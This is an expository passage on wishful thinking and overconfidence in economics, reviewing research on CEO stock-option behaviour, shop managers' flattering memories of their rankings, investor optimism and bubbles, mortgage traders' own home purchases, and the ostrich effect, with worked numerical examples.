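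Suppose a chief executive can buy 100,000 shares at $100 each, the shares now trade at $140, and her options have a year left. She has $2 million in other savings. If she exercises now, she makes $4 million and has $6 million in all. Suppose also that in a year's time the share price is equally likely to be $175 or $112. If she waits, she will make either $7.5 million or $1.2 million, and end up with $9.5 million or $3.2 million. (The example ignores tax, interest and dividends.)

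Waiting earns her $4.35 million on average, which is more than $4 million, but it is a gamble with two thirds of her wealth. If she cares about proportional changes in wealth, like the woman with £1,000 to bet, the gamble is worth only as much to her as having $5.5 million for certain. She should take the $6 million. If she waits anyway, she probably thinks the higher price is more likely than it is. How much more likely depends on how she feels about risk:

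| Her attitude to risk | She waits only if she puts the chance of $175 above |
|---|---|
| She doesn't mind risk at all | 44% |
| She cares about proportional changes in wealth | 58% |
| She is as cautious as Malmendier and Tate assume | 81% |

The true chance is 50 per cent, so a cautious person would wait only if they were very optimistic, while someone who doesn't mind risk might wait without being optimistic at all.

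Malmendier and Tate had records of the options and shares held by the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They looked for three signs of optimism, which could overlap. Of 661 chief executives, 85 had held an option into its last year. The typical option held this long was on a share that had risen by about 250 per cent, so these executives had given up many chances to take a large profit. A total of 113 chief executives had at least twice held options in their fifth year on shares that had risen by more than 67 per cent, and 58 of them repeatedly exercised none of these options. Of 158 long-serving chief executives, 97 had bought more of their company's shares than they sold in most of their early years in the sample.

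The three signs are only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.25 between holding options into the last year and holding them past the fifth, and 0.06 between holding them past the fifth year and buying extra shares. Malmendier and Tate believe all three reflect the same trait, but that is a generous interpretation of such low correlations.

### Spending when there is cash to spend

A chief executive who overrates her company may invest too much, but she will also think that investors undervalue it, and so be reluctant to raise money by selling them new shares.

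Suppose a chief executive runs a company whose existing business is worth $400 million. A new factory would cost $100 million and bring in $85 million, but she overestimates the return by a fifth and expects $102 million. If the company also has $100 million in cash, she builds the factory and loses $15 million. If it has no cash, it must sell new shares. Investors realise that the whole company will be worth $485 million, so they want 20.6 per cent of it in return for $100 million. She thinks it will be worth $502 million, so she believes she would be selling shares worth $103.5 million for $100 million. The $3.5 million she expects to lose on the shares is more than the $2 million she expects to gain from the factory, so she cancels it. Her reluctance to sell shares protects the shareholders in this case. If she also overrated the existing business, that reluctance could stop her from building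 a profitable factory.

Malmendier and Tate therefore predicted that optimistic chief executives' investment would rise and fall more with their companies' cash flow than other chief executives' investment would, and it did. A typical chief executive invested 19 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow, while an overconfident one invested 36 cents, according to *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions* (2005), a summary from Stanford GSB, where Malmendier then taught. The difference was clear only in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, as the theory predicts. Among those companies, chief executives who held stock options into the final year before expiry invested about 50 cents more of each extra dollar than others did.

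The same pattern appears in later data, but it is less robust. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) covers 2,341 companies between 1997 and 2012 and shows a modest difference. The difference disappears if investment is compared with the same year's cash flow, as in many earlier studies, instead of the previous year's.

The option measure also has problems in these years. Malmendier and Tate built it from two databases that should have produced the same results, but the two versions had a correlation of only 0.56. By either version, about 40 per cent of chief executives counted as overconfident, compared with about 20 per cent in the earlier period. Executives may have become more optimistic, but companies also granted far more options in the late 1990s, which gave executives more chances to hold one for too long.

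Companies also don't receive cash at random. A company with good prospects may both earn more and have more worth investing in. Malmendier and Tate dealt with this by using the credit crisis that began in August 2007, when borrowing suddenly became expensive. The crisis did the most harm to companies that happened to have a lot of long-term debt to repay in 2008. Among companies with at least 30 per cent of their long-term debt due that year, chief executives who held options too long cut quarterly investment from 7.1 to 5.0 per cent of the value of plant and equipment. The other chief executives in this group raised it slightly, from 6.0 to 6.8 per cent.

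This is a cleverer test, but it covers only 33 companies and its result is borderline statistically significant. Among the 95 companies with at least 15 per cent of their debt falling due, the gap nearly disappeared in one of the two databases but not in the other. Although no company chose the timing of the crisis, boards did choose their chief executives, so the gap may reflect other differences between the companies.

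### Buying other companies

Takeovers give an optimistic chief executive more room for error, because she can overrate both the company she is buying and what she will do with it. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) studied 394 of the same companies and classed a chief executive as overconfident if she had held an option into its last year although the share price was at least 40 per cent above the exercise price. These executives made an acquisition in 16 per cent of their years in charge, against 11 per cent for the others. Their odds of making one were 65 per cent higher.

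Some of this difference appears within a single company. Keith Crane, who ran Colgate-Palmolive for the first four years of the sample, never held an option to the end of its term and never bought another company. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some of his options to the end and made four acquisitions in 11 years. This is a single example, but the difference remained across the sample when Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives only with others at the same firm.

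The extra deals do not seem to have been good ones. Overconfident executives were especially likely to buy companies in unrelated industries, which investors tend to dislike. When they announced a bid, their company's shares fell by an average of 0.90 per cent over three days, compared with 0.12 per cent for other chief executives. Across the sample, about 11 per cent of chief executives accounted for nearly half of the money that buyers' shareholders lost when bids became public ($2.15 billion out of $4.39 billion). Share prices may also fall because a company's decision to pay with its own shares makes investors suspect that those shares are overpriced, but the gap between the two groups remained after Malmendier and Tate allowed for how the company paid.

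### Did they know something?

Superior knowledge of their companies does not seem to explain why these executives held on to their options, because they did not generally gain by waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared what executives earned from options they kept past the fifth year with what they would have earned by exercising them and investing the proceeds in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Waiting beat the index only 46 per cent of the time. Executives who kept options into the last year would on average have earned more by exercising them anywhere from one to five years earlier, though the difference could be chance. Because options magnify movements in the share price, executives could have expected to beat the index just as a reward for the extra risk, and they did not.

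A few executives may have had good information even if most did not. Malmendier and Tate therefore separated executives who always gained by waiting from those who had lost at least once. Investment by those who had lost was about as sensitive to cash as investment by the whole group, so private information can't explain the pattern.

Some explanations other than overconfidence are easy to set aside. Waiting to exercise options can delay an executive's tax bill, but that gives her no reason to buy other companies. Investors reacted worse to these executives' bids, although they should have welcomed them if the executives were holding options to signal confidence. Inertia is also a poor explanation, because more than two thirds of the executives who held options to the end had made other trades in their company's shares or options in the previous two years.

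Risk tolerance is harder to dismiss as an explanation. As the table of attitudes to risk shows, a person who doesn't mind risk would hold on to stock options without being optimistic. The returns can't rule this out, since such a person would lose little by waiting. Malmendier and Tate reply that such a person should be happy to finance deals with risky borrowing or new shares, whereas their executives preferred cash, though this preference was clear in only some of their tests. They also point out that many executives bought extra shares in a company on which they already depended, which indifference to risk alone doesn't explain.

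Their best evidence may be a simple count of words in the press. They collected articles about each chief executive in five leading business publications and counted how often journalists used words like "confident" and "optimistic" rather than "cautious", "steady" or "frugal". Executives described as confident were more likely to hold on to their options, and they too made more acquisitions. Journalists can mistake charm for confidence, but their descriptions don't depend on executives' tax planning, which could affect when executives exercise their options.

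### What interviewers thought of them

Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021) asked how else executives who hold their options too long differ from their peers in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior management jobs, for about four hours each, and graded them on qualities such as analytical skill and openness to criticism. Of these candidates, 67 had led public companies, and nine of those had held valuable options into the options' final year.

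The nine scored lower than the other 58 on most of the 28 qualities the researchers used, and clearly lower on ten. They had weaker networks, were less organised and less calm under pressure, and were slower to act and less likely to stick to commitments. They also scored lower on analysis, creativity, work ethic, listening and taking criticism. Psychologists have found many of these traits in overconfident people. When Kaplan and colleagues combined the grades into a single score for general ability, the nine scored lower on that too.

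This could mean that less able people overrate themselves more, as the psychologists Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999. Or the nine may not have been optimistic, and may simply have failed to work out when to exercise an option, which is a hard problem. A second measure supports the optimism explanation. Among 28 of the executives whose companies published earnings forecasts, those whose forecasts turned out too high also scored lower on ability, which a poor understanding of options can't explain.

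Low ability might also explain the link between cash and investment, if weaker executives treat the money in the bank as their budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that less able executives did invest more in line with cash. But among executives of similar ability, those who held options too long still followed cash more closely, so the measure seems to capture more than low ability.

The group had only nine executives, so one or two unusual ones could have changed these results, and ghSMART did not grade anyone on overconfidence itself. The option measure also misses optimists whose companies are declining, because a chief executive can hold a valuable option for too long only if the share price has gone up. That may be one reason why the nine executives' companies performed no worse than the rest.

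### Managers who see their rank every quarter

Executives rarely get clear feedback on their ability, because so much else affects a company's fortunes. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies managers who did. Each ran a shop in a chain that sells food and drink. Every quarter the company ranked them all on profit, sales growth, a rating from an undercover customer and an evaluation by a senior manager. It paid them bonuses based on the ranking, typically about 36 per cent of basic pay for the top fifth and 13 per cent for the bottom fifth. Every manager received the full ranking and discussed it with a superior.

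In late 2015, 239 managers took part in a study during their routine meetings. They predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter and earned about $22 if they were right. They also tried to recall their exact rank in the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier, and earned $1.50 if they came within ten places. They could not look up that rank, and the researchers promised to keep their answers from the company.

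A third of the managers predicted they would finish in the top fifth, and only a tenth expected to finish in the bottom fifth. Of all the managers, 47 per cent finished lower than they had predicted and 17 per cent finished higher. Huffman and colleagues did not treat this as proof of bias, because a statistical test could not rule out that the managers had formed their beliefs reasonably. As Benoît and Dubra showed with drivers, well-informed people can reasonably arrive at flattering beliefs.

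Huffman and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with what each manager's record justified. Past results were a useful but imperfect guide. A manager who finished in the bottom fifth had a 43 per cent chance of finishing there again the next quarter and a 5 per cent chance of reaching the top fifth. The researchers used eight quarters of results to calculate the most likely finish for each of the 77 managers with long enough records. Of these managers, 48 per cent had predicted a better finish, 21 per cent a worse one and 31 per cent the same one.

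Private information that past ranks did not reflect does not seem to explain the managers' overoptimism. If they had started the job with private reasons for confidence, several years of rankings should have corrected any mistake, but managers with at least two years' experience predicted no better than newer ones, with about 35 per cent right in each group. Huffman and colleagues also worked out which pattern of private information would best explain the predictions, assuming that managers reasoned perfectly. This still left 43 per cent too optimistic and 25 per cent too pessimistic, compared with 45 and 26 per cent when they assumed no private information. Accurate information can't explain the predictions much better, because it has to lower some managers' expectations as well as raise others'.

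### How a kind memory defeats feedback

The managers may have stayed optimistic by misremembering their past performance. Only about a fifth of them recalled their second-quarter rank to within ten places. Another 56 per cent remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and 24 per cent a worse one. On average, they overestimated their rank by more than 30 places. Managers who had finished near the top remembered accurately, and errors were more common among those who had ranked lower. Managers near the bottom had little room to err except by overestimating their rank, but the results were similar when Huffman and colleagues left out the bottom fifth.

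Managers who remembered their performance as better than it was also tended to be too optimistic about the future. Their predictions for the coming quarter were about twice as closely related to the rank they remembered as to the rank they had actually achieved.

This differs slightly from asymmetric updating, because the error comes after the news has arrived. A manager could take bad news seriously in April and by October remember it as better than it was. Suppose there are two kinds of manager, equally common. Strong managers finish in the top half of the ranking in 70 per cent of quarters, and weak ones in 30 per cent. In her first ten quarters, a weak manager has three good results and seven poor ones. The table shows the probability she should assign to being strong if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly to what she remembers.

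| What she remembers | Good quarters | Poor quarters | Chance that she is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as it happened | 3 | 7 | 3% |
| Two poor quarters as good ones | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Three poor quarters as good ones | 6 | 4 | 84% |

If she misreads two of the ten quarters, she has learned nothing from two and a half years of feedback. If she misreads three, she is more wrong than she was on her first day. More feedback, misread at the same rate, would make her still more wrong. After twenty quarters, six good and fourteen poor, she would be 97 per cent sure that she is strong.

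A manager could avoid this if she knew that she remembered the past too favourably and allowed for it. Huffman and colleagues built a model with three kinds of manager: those who remember accurately, those who misremember but allow for it, and those who misremember and trust their memories. In the version that best fitted the data, these groups made up 29, 31 and 40 per cent of managers respectively. The model accounted for the managers' tendency towards optimism, since its errors were nearly balanced, with 24 per cent of managers more optimistic than it predicted and 23 per cent less.

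A good fit is to be expected, because the researchers assigned each manager to the kind that best matched her own prediction. But even when the researchers treated all the managers as the same kind, including the kind that fitted worst, the model fitted the data better than the versions without memory errors.

### Where is the wish?

All chief executives want their share price to rise, so researchers cannot compare them with a similar group that wants the opposite. Malmendier and Tate mention three conditions that psychologists think encourage overconfidence: a sense of control, a strong commitment to a good outcome, and vague standards for judging success. Only commitment involves desire. If it were the main cause, the executives with the most at stake should be the most optimistic, but Malmendier and Tate found no consistent link between how much of the company an executive owned and their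 signs of optimism. This is a weak test because ownership depends on many things, including how much stock the board grants.

Executives could also become too optimistic by learning from their own unusually successful careers. Companies promote people whose bold decisions have worked, and some of those people were lucky. Someone whose projects have nearly all succeeded has good reason to think she is skilled, even if she isn't. Malmendier and Tate suggest that the long rise in share prices after 1987 may similarly have taught a generation of executives to expect further gains.

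Executives can be overconfident without being optimistic. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed a survey in which finance chiefs gave a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's future return. The return fell inside the range only 36 per cent of the time. A range can be too narrow whether the forecast at its centre is optimistic or pessimistic, so wishful thinking is not an obvious explanation.

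The evidence on shop managers comes closer to showing a motive. Their memory errors tended to flatter them, and this bias was weakest for a bonus that depended on a whole area's performance and so reflected less on the manager personally. Both results are consistent with managers protecting their self-esteem.

Flattering memories could also arise without wishful thinking. A manager who has forgotten her rank has to guess it, and if she already believes she is good, she will guess a good one. Her optimism would then produce the flattering memory. Top ranks may also be easier to remember because the company celebrates them with parties. Huffman and colleagues controlled for how unusual the quarter had been for each manager and for signs of ability and attentiveness, and still found the link between memory and optimism. But nobody varied managers' reasons to care about their rank while keeping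 everything else the same, and Huffman and colleagues say that other causes may also contribute.

In laboratory studies, Zimmermann and, in 2025, Cordes and colleagues found that people had self-serving memories after a single test. This makes it more plausible that the managers' errors were motivated too, though taking one test is very different from working in a job with a ranking every quarter.

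Conlon notes that researchers have also found biased expectations alongside matching memory errors in people's beliefs about their own self-control and about stock market returns. Finding the two errors together can't show whether people distort the past because they want a hopeful future, or misremember it for some other reason and forecast from what they remember.

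## Investors' optimism and asset prices

Most investors choose what they own, whereas chief executives receive shares and options in their own companies as part of their pay. An investor who expects her airline shares to rise may therefore have bought them because she was already optimistic. Her optimism is wishful thinking only if it came from owning the shares. Even then, it will affect the price only if enough investors share it and few bet against them.

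### Why owning something makes it look better

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £150 or £50 in a year. Ignoring interest and assuming investors are indifferent to risk, it is worth £100 today. A man who doesn't own the share gains nothing by thinking the higher price more likely, but if he owns it, the thought makes his year more pleasant. If his hopes multiply the odds of £150 by 1.5 in Caplin and Leahy's formula, he puts its chance at 60 per cent and values the share at £110. Before he owned it, he would have paid at most £100 for it, but now he won't sell it for less than £110.

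This assumes he doesn't foresee his change of mind. If he does, he will pay more than £100, because he is buying a year of pleasant expectations along with the share. Reluctant sellers and eager buyers would both push the price up.

Unbiased investors could push the price back down by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, point out that borrowing shares is costly, that lenders can demand them back, and that short sellers can run out of money if the price rises further before it falls. Betting against house prices is even harder, because repeated attempts to create a market for such bets have attracted few traders. Short sellers also have a reason to believe wishfully that the price will fall. But every borrowed share they sell goes to a new owner, so investors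 always have more money bet on a rise than on a fall.

### Optimists save less

Caplin and Leahy work out how wishful thinking would affect a market in three cases. In the first, people's incomes vary unpredictably from year to year, and they can protect themselves only by saving in a safe bond. Some people have accurate expectations, and the rest are wishful thinkers who overestimate their chances of a good income.

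Suppose a woman earns £40,000 this year and is equally likely to earn £20,000 or £60,000 next year. If she earns no interest, cares equally about both years and cares about proportional changes in her spending, she should save about £4,500. She will save about £2,900 if she thinks the chance of earning £60,000 is 60 per cent, and about £1,100 if she thinks it is 70 per cent. Over many years, wishful thinkers therefore end up poorer than other people.

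Wishful thinkers who are optimistic about their wages also raise the interest rate, because borrowers have to offer more when fewer people want to save. A higher interest rate lowers the price of bonds. A bond that pays £100 next year costs about £98 if the interest rate is 2 per cent and £95 if it is 5 per cent. (Caplin and Leahy later write that wishful thinkers drive the bond's price up, which contradicts their own result.) So optimism about something other than an asset, in this case wages, can lower the asset's price. If people could also buy risky assets and were too hopeful about the returns, they might save either more or less.

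### Trading on the same news

Economists find it surprisingly hard to explain why investors trade so much. If someone offers to sell you a share, you should wonder what she knows. Milgrom and Stokey showed in 1982 that if everyone is rational, and knows that everyone else is, private information alone gives people no reason to trade, because an offer to trade gives the information away. Caplin and Leahy's second case shows how a wishful thinker can get around this. There are two assets and four equally likely states of the world:

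| State | Asset A pays | Asset B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both assets pay 3 on average, so an unbiased investor doesn't mind which he holds. A wishful thinker prefers A, because holding it lets her believe she will probably get 6. With θ (how easily she can fool herself) set to 1, she would be 95 per cent sure of state 1 if she held A and would expect a payoff of 5.8, compared with 3.8 if she held B. So she holds A, leaving B to the unbiased investor.

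Both investors then learn that the state is either 3 or 4. Asset A will now pay 2 for certain, which leaves the wishful investor no room for optimism. Asset B will pay either 3 or 1, and if she held it she would put the chance that it pays 3 at 88 per cent, so she offers to swap A for B. The unbiased investor still expects 2 from either asset, so he has no reason to refuse.

The trade would still happen even if she alone had heard the news. He would infer from her offer that the state must be 3 or 4. They would still disagree about which is more likely, and he would know this but not care. News therefore affects wishful thinkers by changing both the odds and what is worth hoping for.

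The example shows that wishful thinking can cause trade, but Caplin and Leahy chose the payoffs to produce that result. They also assume that the wishful thinker never learns from experience that she is too optimistic. Heavy trading is weak evidence for their theory, because any lasting disagreement between investors can produce it.

### How a bubble could grow

Caplin and Leahy's third case is a sketch of a bubble, a period when the price of an asset rises well above what an unbiased investor would pay. It follows the four stages that the historian Charles Kindleberger described in 1978.

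1. A new technology appears, such as the railways or the internet. Nobody knows whether it will work, or whether it will transform the economy or just make modest profits. Wishful thinkers like it because it is uncertain and could pay a lot. They have little effect on the price at first, because they have less money than other people.
2. Early news is good. The wishful thinkers have put more of their money into the new shares than other people have, so their wealth grows fastest. They may also read each piece of good news as better than it is. They bid the price up, which makes them richer still, while unbiased investors begin to think the shares are overpriced.
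3. Bad news arrives and the wishful thinkers play it down, so the price stays high for a while.
4. The evidence becomes too strong to explain away, and the price collapses.

Suppose wishful thinkers have £10 million, of which £8 million is in the new shares, and everyone else has £90 million, of which £22 million is in the new shares. If the share price triples, the wishful thinkers have £26 million and the others £134 million. The wishful thinkers' proportion of total wealth has risen from 10 to 16 per cent, although nobody has become more optimistic.

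A rival explanation is that investors extrapolate, expecting prices that have risen to keep rising. This could produce the same four stages without wishful thinking. Extrapolators should expect further gains whether or not they own the asset, while wishful thinkers have a reason to be more optimistic if they own it.

The theory is also hard to reconcile with the equity premium, the much higher return that shares have historically paid compared with safe bonds. If most investors were wishful about shares, they would have bid up the prices and earned less. Caplin and Leahy acknowledge that economists can explain the premium better by assuming that investors prepare for the worst. They suggest that wishful thinkers only occasionally get rich enough to move prices. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it can then explain both ordinary prices and bubbles. A good test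 would be to check whether the most optimistic investors own a growing fraction of wealth as a bubble inflates.

### Investors who trust only themselves

Investors can also be wishful about their own judgement. Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2024), in *Choosing to Disagree*, model a market in which each investor has her own private information about a share, all of it equally reliable. The share price reflects this information imperfectly because some people trade for unrelated reasons. Each investor chooses how reliable she believes her own and other people's information to be. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, she weighs the pleasure of her beliefs against the money she will lose by trading on them.

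Suppose a share costs £100 and an investor's own information suggests that it is worth £110. If she is rational, she will infer from the lower price that other people's information is less favourable, so she might lower her estimate to £104 and buy a few shares. If she believes that other people know nothing, she can keep her estimate of £110 and look forward to a profit of £10 per share.

An investor has a reason to overrate her own information, because feeling sure of the future is more pleasant than feeling unsure. Dismissing other people's information has two opposite effects. She learns less from the price, so she feels less sure, which Banerjee and colleagues call the information effect. But she also expects to make more money by trading against people she thinks know little, which they call the speculative effect.

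When prices contain little information, the speculative effect is stronger and everybody ignores them. If everyone else ignored a more informative price, an investor would gain less by trading against them and would find the price too useful to ignore. So a minority learn from the price while most investors still ignore it, even though they all started out the same. As prices become more informative, this majority first shrinks and then grows. When prices are almost perfectly informative, nearly everybody ignores them, because they lose very little by doing so.

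The model predicts more trading and higher average returns than there would be among rational investors. Higher returns mean that shares are cheaper to begin with, so this kind of wishful thinking doesn't inflate prices as Caplin and Leahy's bubble does. An investor who is wishful about her own judgement can be just as happy betting that a share will fall as that it will rise.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a test that uses investors' forecasts. An investor who ignores the price will miss the good news in a recent rise, and the share will then do better than she forecast. Her forecast errors should therefore be positively correlated with past returns. This should be true of all investors when prices contain little information, but only of some when prices contain a lot, while others should expect too much after a rise. Investors who extrapolate would expect too much after a rise whether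 or not prices were informative.

### Do owners expect more?

Bénabou cites surveys by Case and Shiller of homeowners in four American metropolitan areas during two housing booms, in 1988 and 2003. About 90 per cent expected local prices to rise over the next several years. On average, they expected their own homes to gain between 9 and 15 per cent a year for ten years. A house that gained 9 per cent a year would be worth 2.4 times as much after ten years, and one that gained 15 per cent would be worth four times as much.

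These owners were optimistic, but prices had been rising quickly and they may simply have expected this to continue. Detecting the effect of ownership would require comparing them with tenants in the same streets who hoped to buy and so would have liked prices to fall. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who expect prices to rise are more likely to buy.

The same problem affects evidence about business owners. Caplin and Leahy cite a survey in which two thirds of entrepreneurs believed their firm would do better than similar firms run by other people, and a study that found the median entrepreneur earned 35 per cent less than they probably would have as an employee. But optimistic people may be more likely to start firms, and some may accept lower pay to be their own boss.

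Better evidence comes from Ito (1990), whose work Caplin and Leahy summarise. Ito surveyed Japanese firms about the exchange rate. Exporters gain when the yen is weak, because their foreign earnings are then worth more at home, and importers gain when it is strong. Exporters tended to expect a weaker yen and importers a stronger one. Firms are unlikely to have become exporters or importers because of short-term forecasts for the yen. Extrapolation can't easily explain the difference either, since both groups could see the same past exchange rates. Nor can caution, which should have made exporters plan for the strong yen that would hurt them. However, exporters and importers talk to different customers and banks, so they may have had different information.

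Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2010) tested whether having a stake changes people's beliefs. They paid participants for accurate predictions, then gave them a stake in the outcomes and asked them to predict again. Participants tended to reverse their prediction when the outcome they had thought less likely would pay them more. The experimenters assigned the stakes, so the change cannot be due to optimists choosing to take a stake. In Mayraz's price-forecasting experiment, "farmers" similarly predicted higher prices than "bakers". These experiments show that a stake can change a forecast, but not that the change is large enough to affect the price in a real market, where the people with the most money may be the least biased.

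### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms bought huge numbers of home loans, bundled them and sold shares in the bundles to investors, a practice called securitisation. Many people later suspected that the firms' staff knew house prices would crash and carried on because it paid well. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at what those staff did with their own homes, where they had a strong reason to act on what they believed.

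The researchers took 400 mid-level securitisation managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the registration list for the industry's main conference in early 2006. They compared them with 400 equity analysts, who mostly worked for similar firms but did not cover housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practise property law. Public records showed every home that each person had bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. The first two rows of the table show yearly averages for 2004 to 2006, when prices were rising fastest.

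| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one, per 100 homeowners | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, per 100 homeowners | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Gain or loss from trading homes in 2000–10, compared with keeping the ones they had | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Average income of buyers, 2000–03 | $246,000 | $360,000 | $170,000 |
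| Average income of buyers, 2004–06 | $339,000 | $418,000 | $174,000 |

The managers do not seem to have foreseen the crash. They were no quicker than the others to sell and, if anything, quicker to buy. The difference in buying was clearest in 2005, when they made 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners and the analysts made 7. The gap between the managers and the lawyers that year could be due to chance.

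Securitisation managers could afford more expensive homes because their incomes had risen by 37 per cent, but someone who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, and would have bought cautiously. The managers paid about 3.4 times their income for a home during the boom, compared with 3.2 times before it. In 2007 and 2008 they sold these homes faster than the other groups did, especially if they had lost their jobs, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

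They also did not borrow heavily to pass the danger on to their banks, as they might have if they had known about it. The typical loan was about 80 per cent of the price in every group, and they did not favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue borrowers who default.

None of this shows that the managers were too optimistic because they wanted to be. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests cannot distinguish between reasons for not seeing the crash coming, and that even a rational person might have missed it. One plausible reason is that the managers expected past price rises to continue. The gap between managers and analysts was widest in Southern California, where prices had risen the most, though that comparison includes only 52 people. People who like property may also choose to work in mortgages. The managers were already buying clearly more homes than the analysts in 2002,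 before the most extreme years of the boom, which could mean that they had always been keener on housing.

Two findings fit wishful thinking better. First, the managers' salaries already depended on the housing market, so prudent managers would have owned less property than other people, just as the prudent owner of Kovach's umbrella shop would bet on sunshine, but they bought more. Second, managers at firms that issued and sold the bundles lost 7.2 per cent by trading their own homes, while those who worked for the investors who bought the bundles lost 1.6 per cent. If inside knowledge had shaped their decisions, the sellers should have done better, since they were in the best position to know how bad the loans were. But they also had the strongest motive to believe that the loans were sound.

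### Investors who don't look

An investor can protect a pleasant belief by not checking whether it is true, just as many people at risk of Huntington disease decline a test. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi called this the ostrich effect in 2009. They found that account holders at the American fund manager Vanguard and in the Swedish state pension system looked at their investments more often after the market had risen.

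Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, studied the effect in more detail, using 100,000 randomly chosen Vanguard retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. These investors received no paper statements, so logging in was their main way of seeing how their investments were doing. The number who logged in was 9.5 per cent lower on days after the American stock market fell. It was also lower when investors in general expected volatile prices.

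Most investors were not logging in to trade. Over the two years, the typical investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one. Logins rose by about 4 per cent for each front-page story about the market in two leading newspapers, but the ostrich effect remained after the researchers allowed for this. Limited attention, the idea that people look only when it is worth the effort, doesn't easily explain the pattern either, because falling prices can make it more useful to look.

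Investors who held only bonds did the opposite and logged in more often when the stock market was down. They had no share losses to avoid, and may have enjoyed seeing the losses they had escaped. But people did not avoid all bad news. They logged in more after the market had fallen by more than about 3 per cent in a day than after a flat day, and many checked their accounts during the crash of 2008.

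Most "ostriches", investors who avoid checking their accounts after the market falls, would already have known that it had fallen. They avoided the sight of their own balance, which does not necessarily mean they were defending a hopeful belief about their savings. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people avoid learning bad news or just dislike looking at it.

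One study used the records of a British online broker from 2012 to 2016 to follow about 69,000 accounts for five days after the investor bought a share, during which the investor made no other trades. Investors were more likely to log in on days after the new share had risen than on days after it had fallen. The raw difference was about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 45 per cent, and it fell to 1.5 points after the researchers allowed for the market and the investor's other shares. This implies that investors already had some idea of how the share was doing before they logged in. They also went back to look at gains when there was nothing new to see. Among those who logged in on a Saturday, people whose share had risen on Friday were more likely to log in again on Sunday, although the market was closed all weekend.

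Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first, they asked investors to name their most valuable shareholding, emailed them its performance over the past six months, and offered to pay them to answer more questions about it. Investors were 20.8 per cent more likely to accept if the share had gained than if it had lost. In the second, doubling the payment had less effect than whether the share had gained or lost. In the third, promising extra information about the share made little difference. The researchers could not control whose shares rose, so investors with gains may also have been more willing to answer for other reasons.

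The ostrich effect is therefore weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it first seems. Someone who knows she has lost money and prefers not to dwell on it has an accurate belief. Avoiding painful reminders seems to be common, and the World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018) describes selective attention to ordinary bank accounts, where people should be much surer of the balance. But the habit could lead to false beliefs over time. An investor who often looks at her successes and rarely at her failures may come to remember more successes, like the shop managers who remembered their rankings as better than they were.

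Avoiding their accounts also affects how much investors trade. The British investors bought and sold fewer of their other shares when a recent purchase had lost money, almost entirely because they logged in less. In the American accounts, fewer investors logged in after a fall than after a rise, but those who did were more likely to trade, so total trading hardly changed. Investors who stay away neither buy nor sell, so it is hard to tell whether their absence makes a falling market fall further or helps to steady it.

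## Whether wishful beliefs help or harm those who hold them

An investor who stops looking at her account spares herself some unhappiness, but she may also hold on to bad investments for too long. Whether she is better off depends on how much the unhappiness matters and on what she would have done if she had looked. Researchers have found it easier to show that a belief is false than that it hurts the person who holds it, and some argue that many false beliefs do people good.

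### Comfort while waiting

The most obvious benefit of wishful beliefs is comfort, which is the basis of Brunnermeier and Parker's model and of Caplin and Leahy's. There is less evidence that wishful people actually feel better. In *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021) estimated the risk of severe illness, if infected, for 492 people in one Texas county. People at high risk accepted that the disease would hit them harder, but they rated their chance of catching it lower than people at low risk rated theirs, even after adjustment for job and household size. They also felt less stressed, depressed and helpless than people at low risk.

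Their optimism may have comforted them, or calm people may see less danger. People at high risk also tend to be older, and older people may have been calmer for other reasons. People at high risk were generally no more careful during the local lockdown than people at low risk, and they had recently travelled more within Texas, so even if their optimism comforted them, it may also have harmed them.

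The comfort of a wishful belief also ends once the outcome is known. In the simple version of Brunnermeier and Parker's formula, a woman who was 82 per cent sure of winning her bet feels no worse when she loses than a woman who was 60 per cent sure. If disappointment hurts, the belief that serves her best is closer to the true odds, and could even be more pessimistic than them.

### Confidence that gets work done

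A hopeful belief can also get people to do things that are good for them. This argument, which Bénabou and Tirole made in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), applies to people who give extra weight to the present and so put off work they had meant to do.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to study for a professional exam. She values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at minus 30. A month ahead, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so she wants to study if her chance of passing is above 30 per cent. When the day comes to start, the effort is immediate but the reward is still distant, and she values the reward only two thirds as much as before. She will now start only if her chance is above 45 per cent, because 45 per cent of 67 is about 30.

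If her true chance is 40 per cent and she knows it, she will plan to study and then give up, although studying would have been worth 10 to her on average. If she believes her chance is 50 per cent, she will study. The table compares knowing the truth with believing the chance is 50 per cent, for three women with different true chances.

| True chance of passing | Result if she knows it | Result if she thinks it is 50% |
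|---|---|---|
| 25% | Gives up: 0 | Studies: −5 |
| 40% | Gives up: 0 | Studies: 10 |
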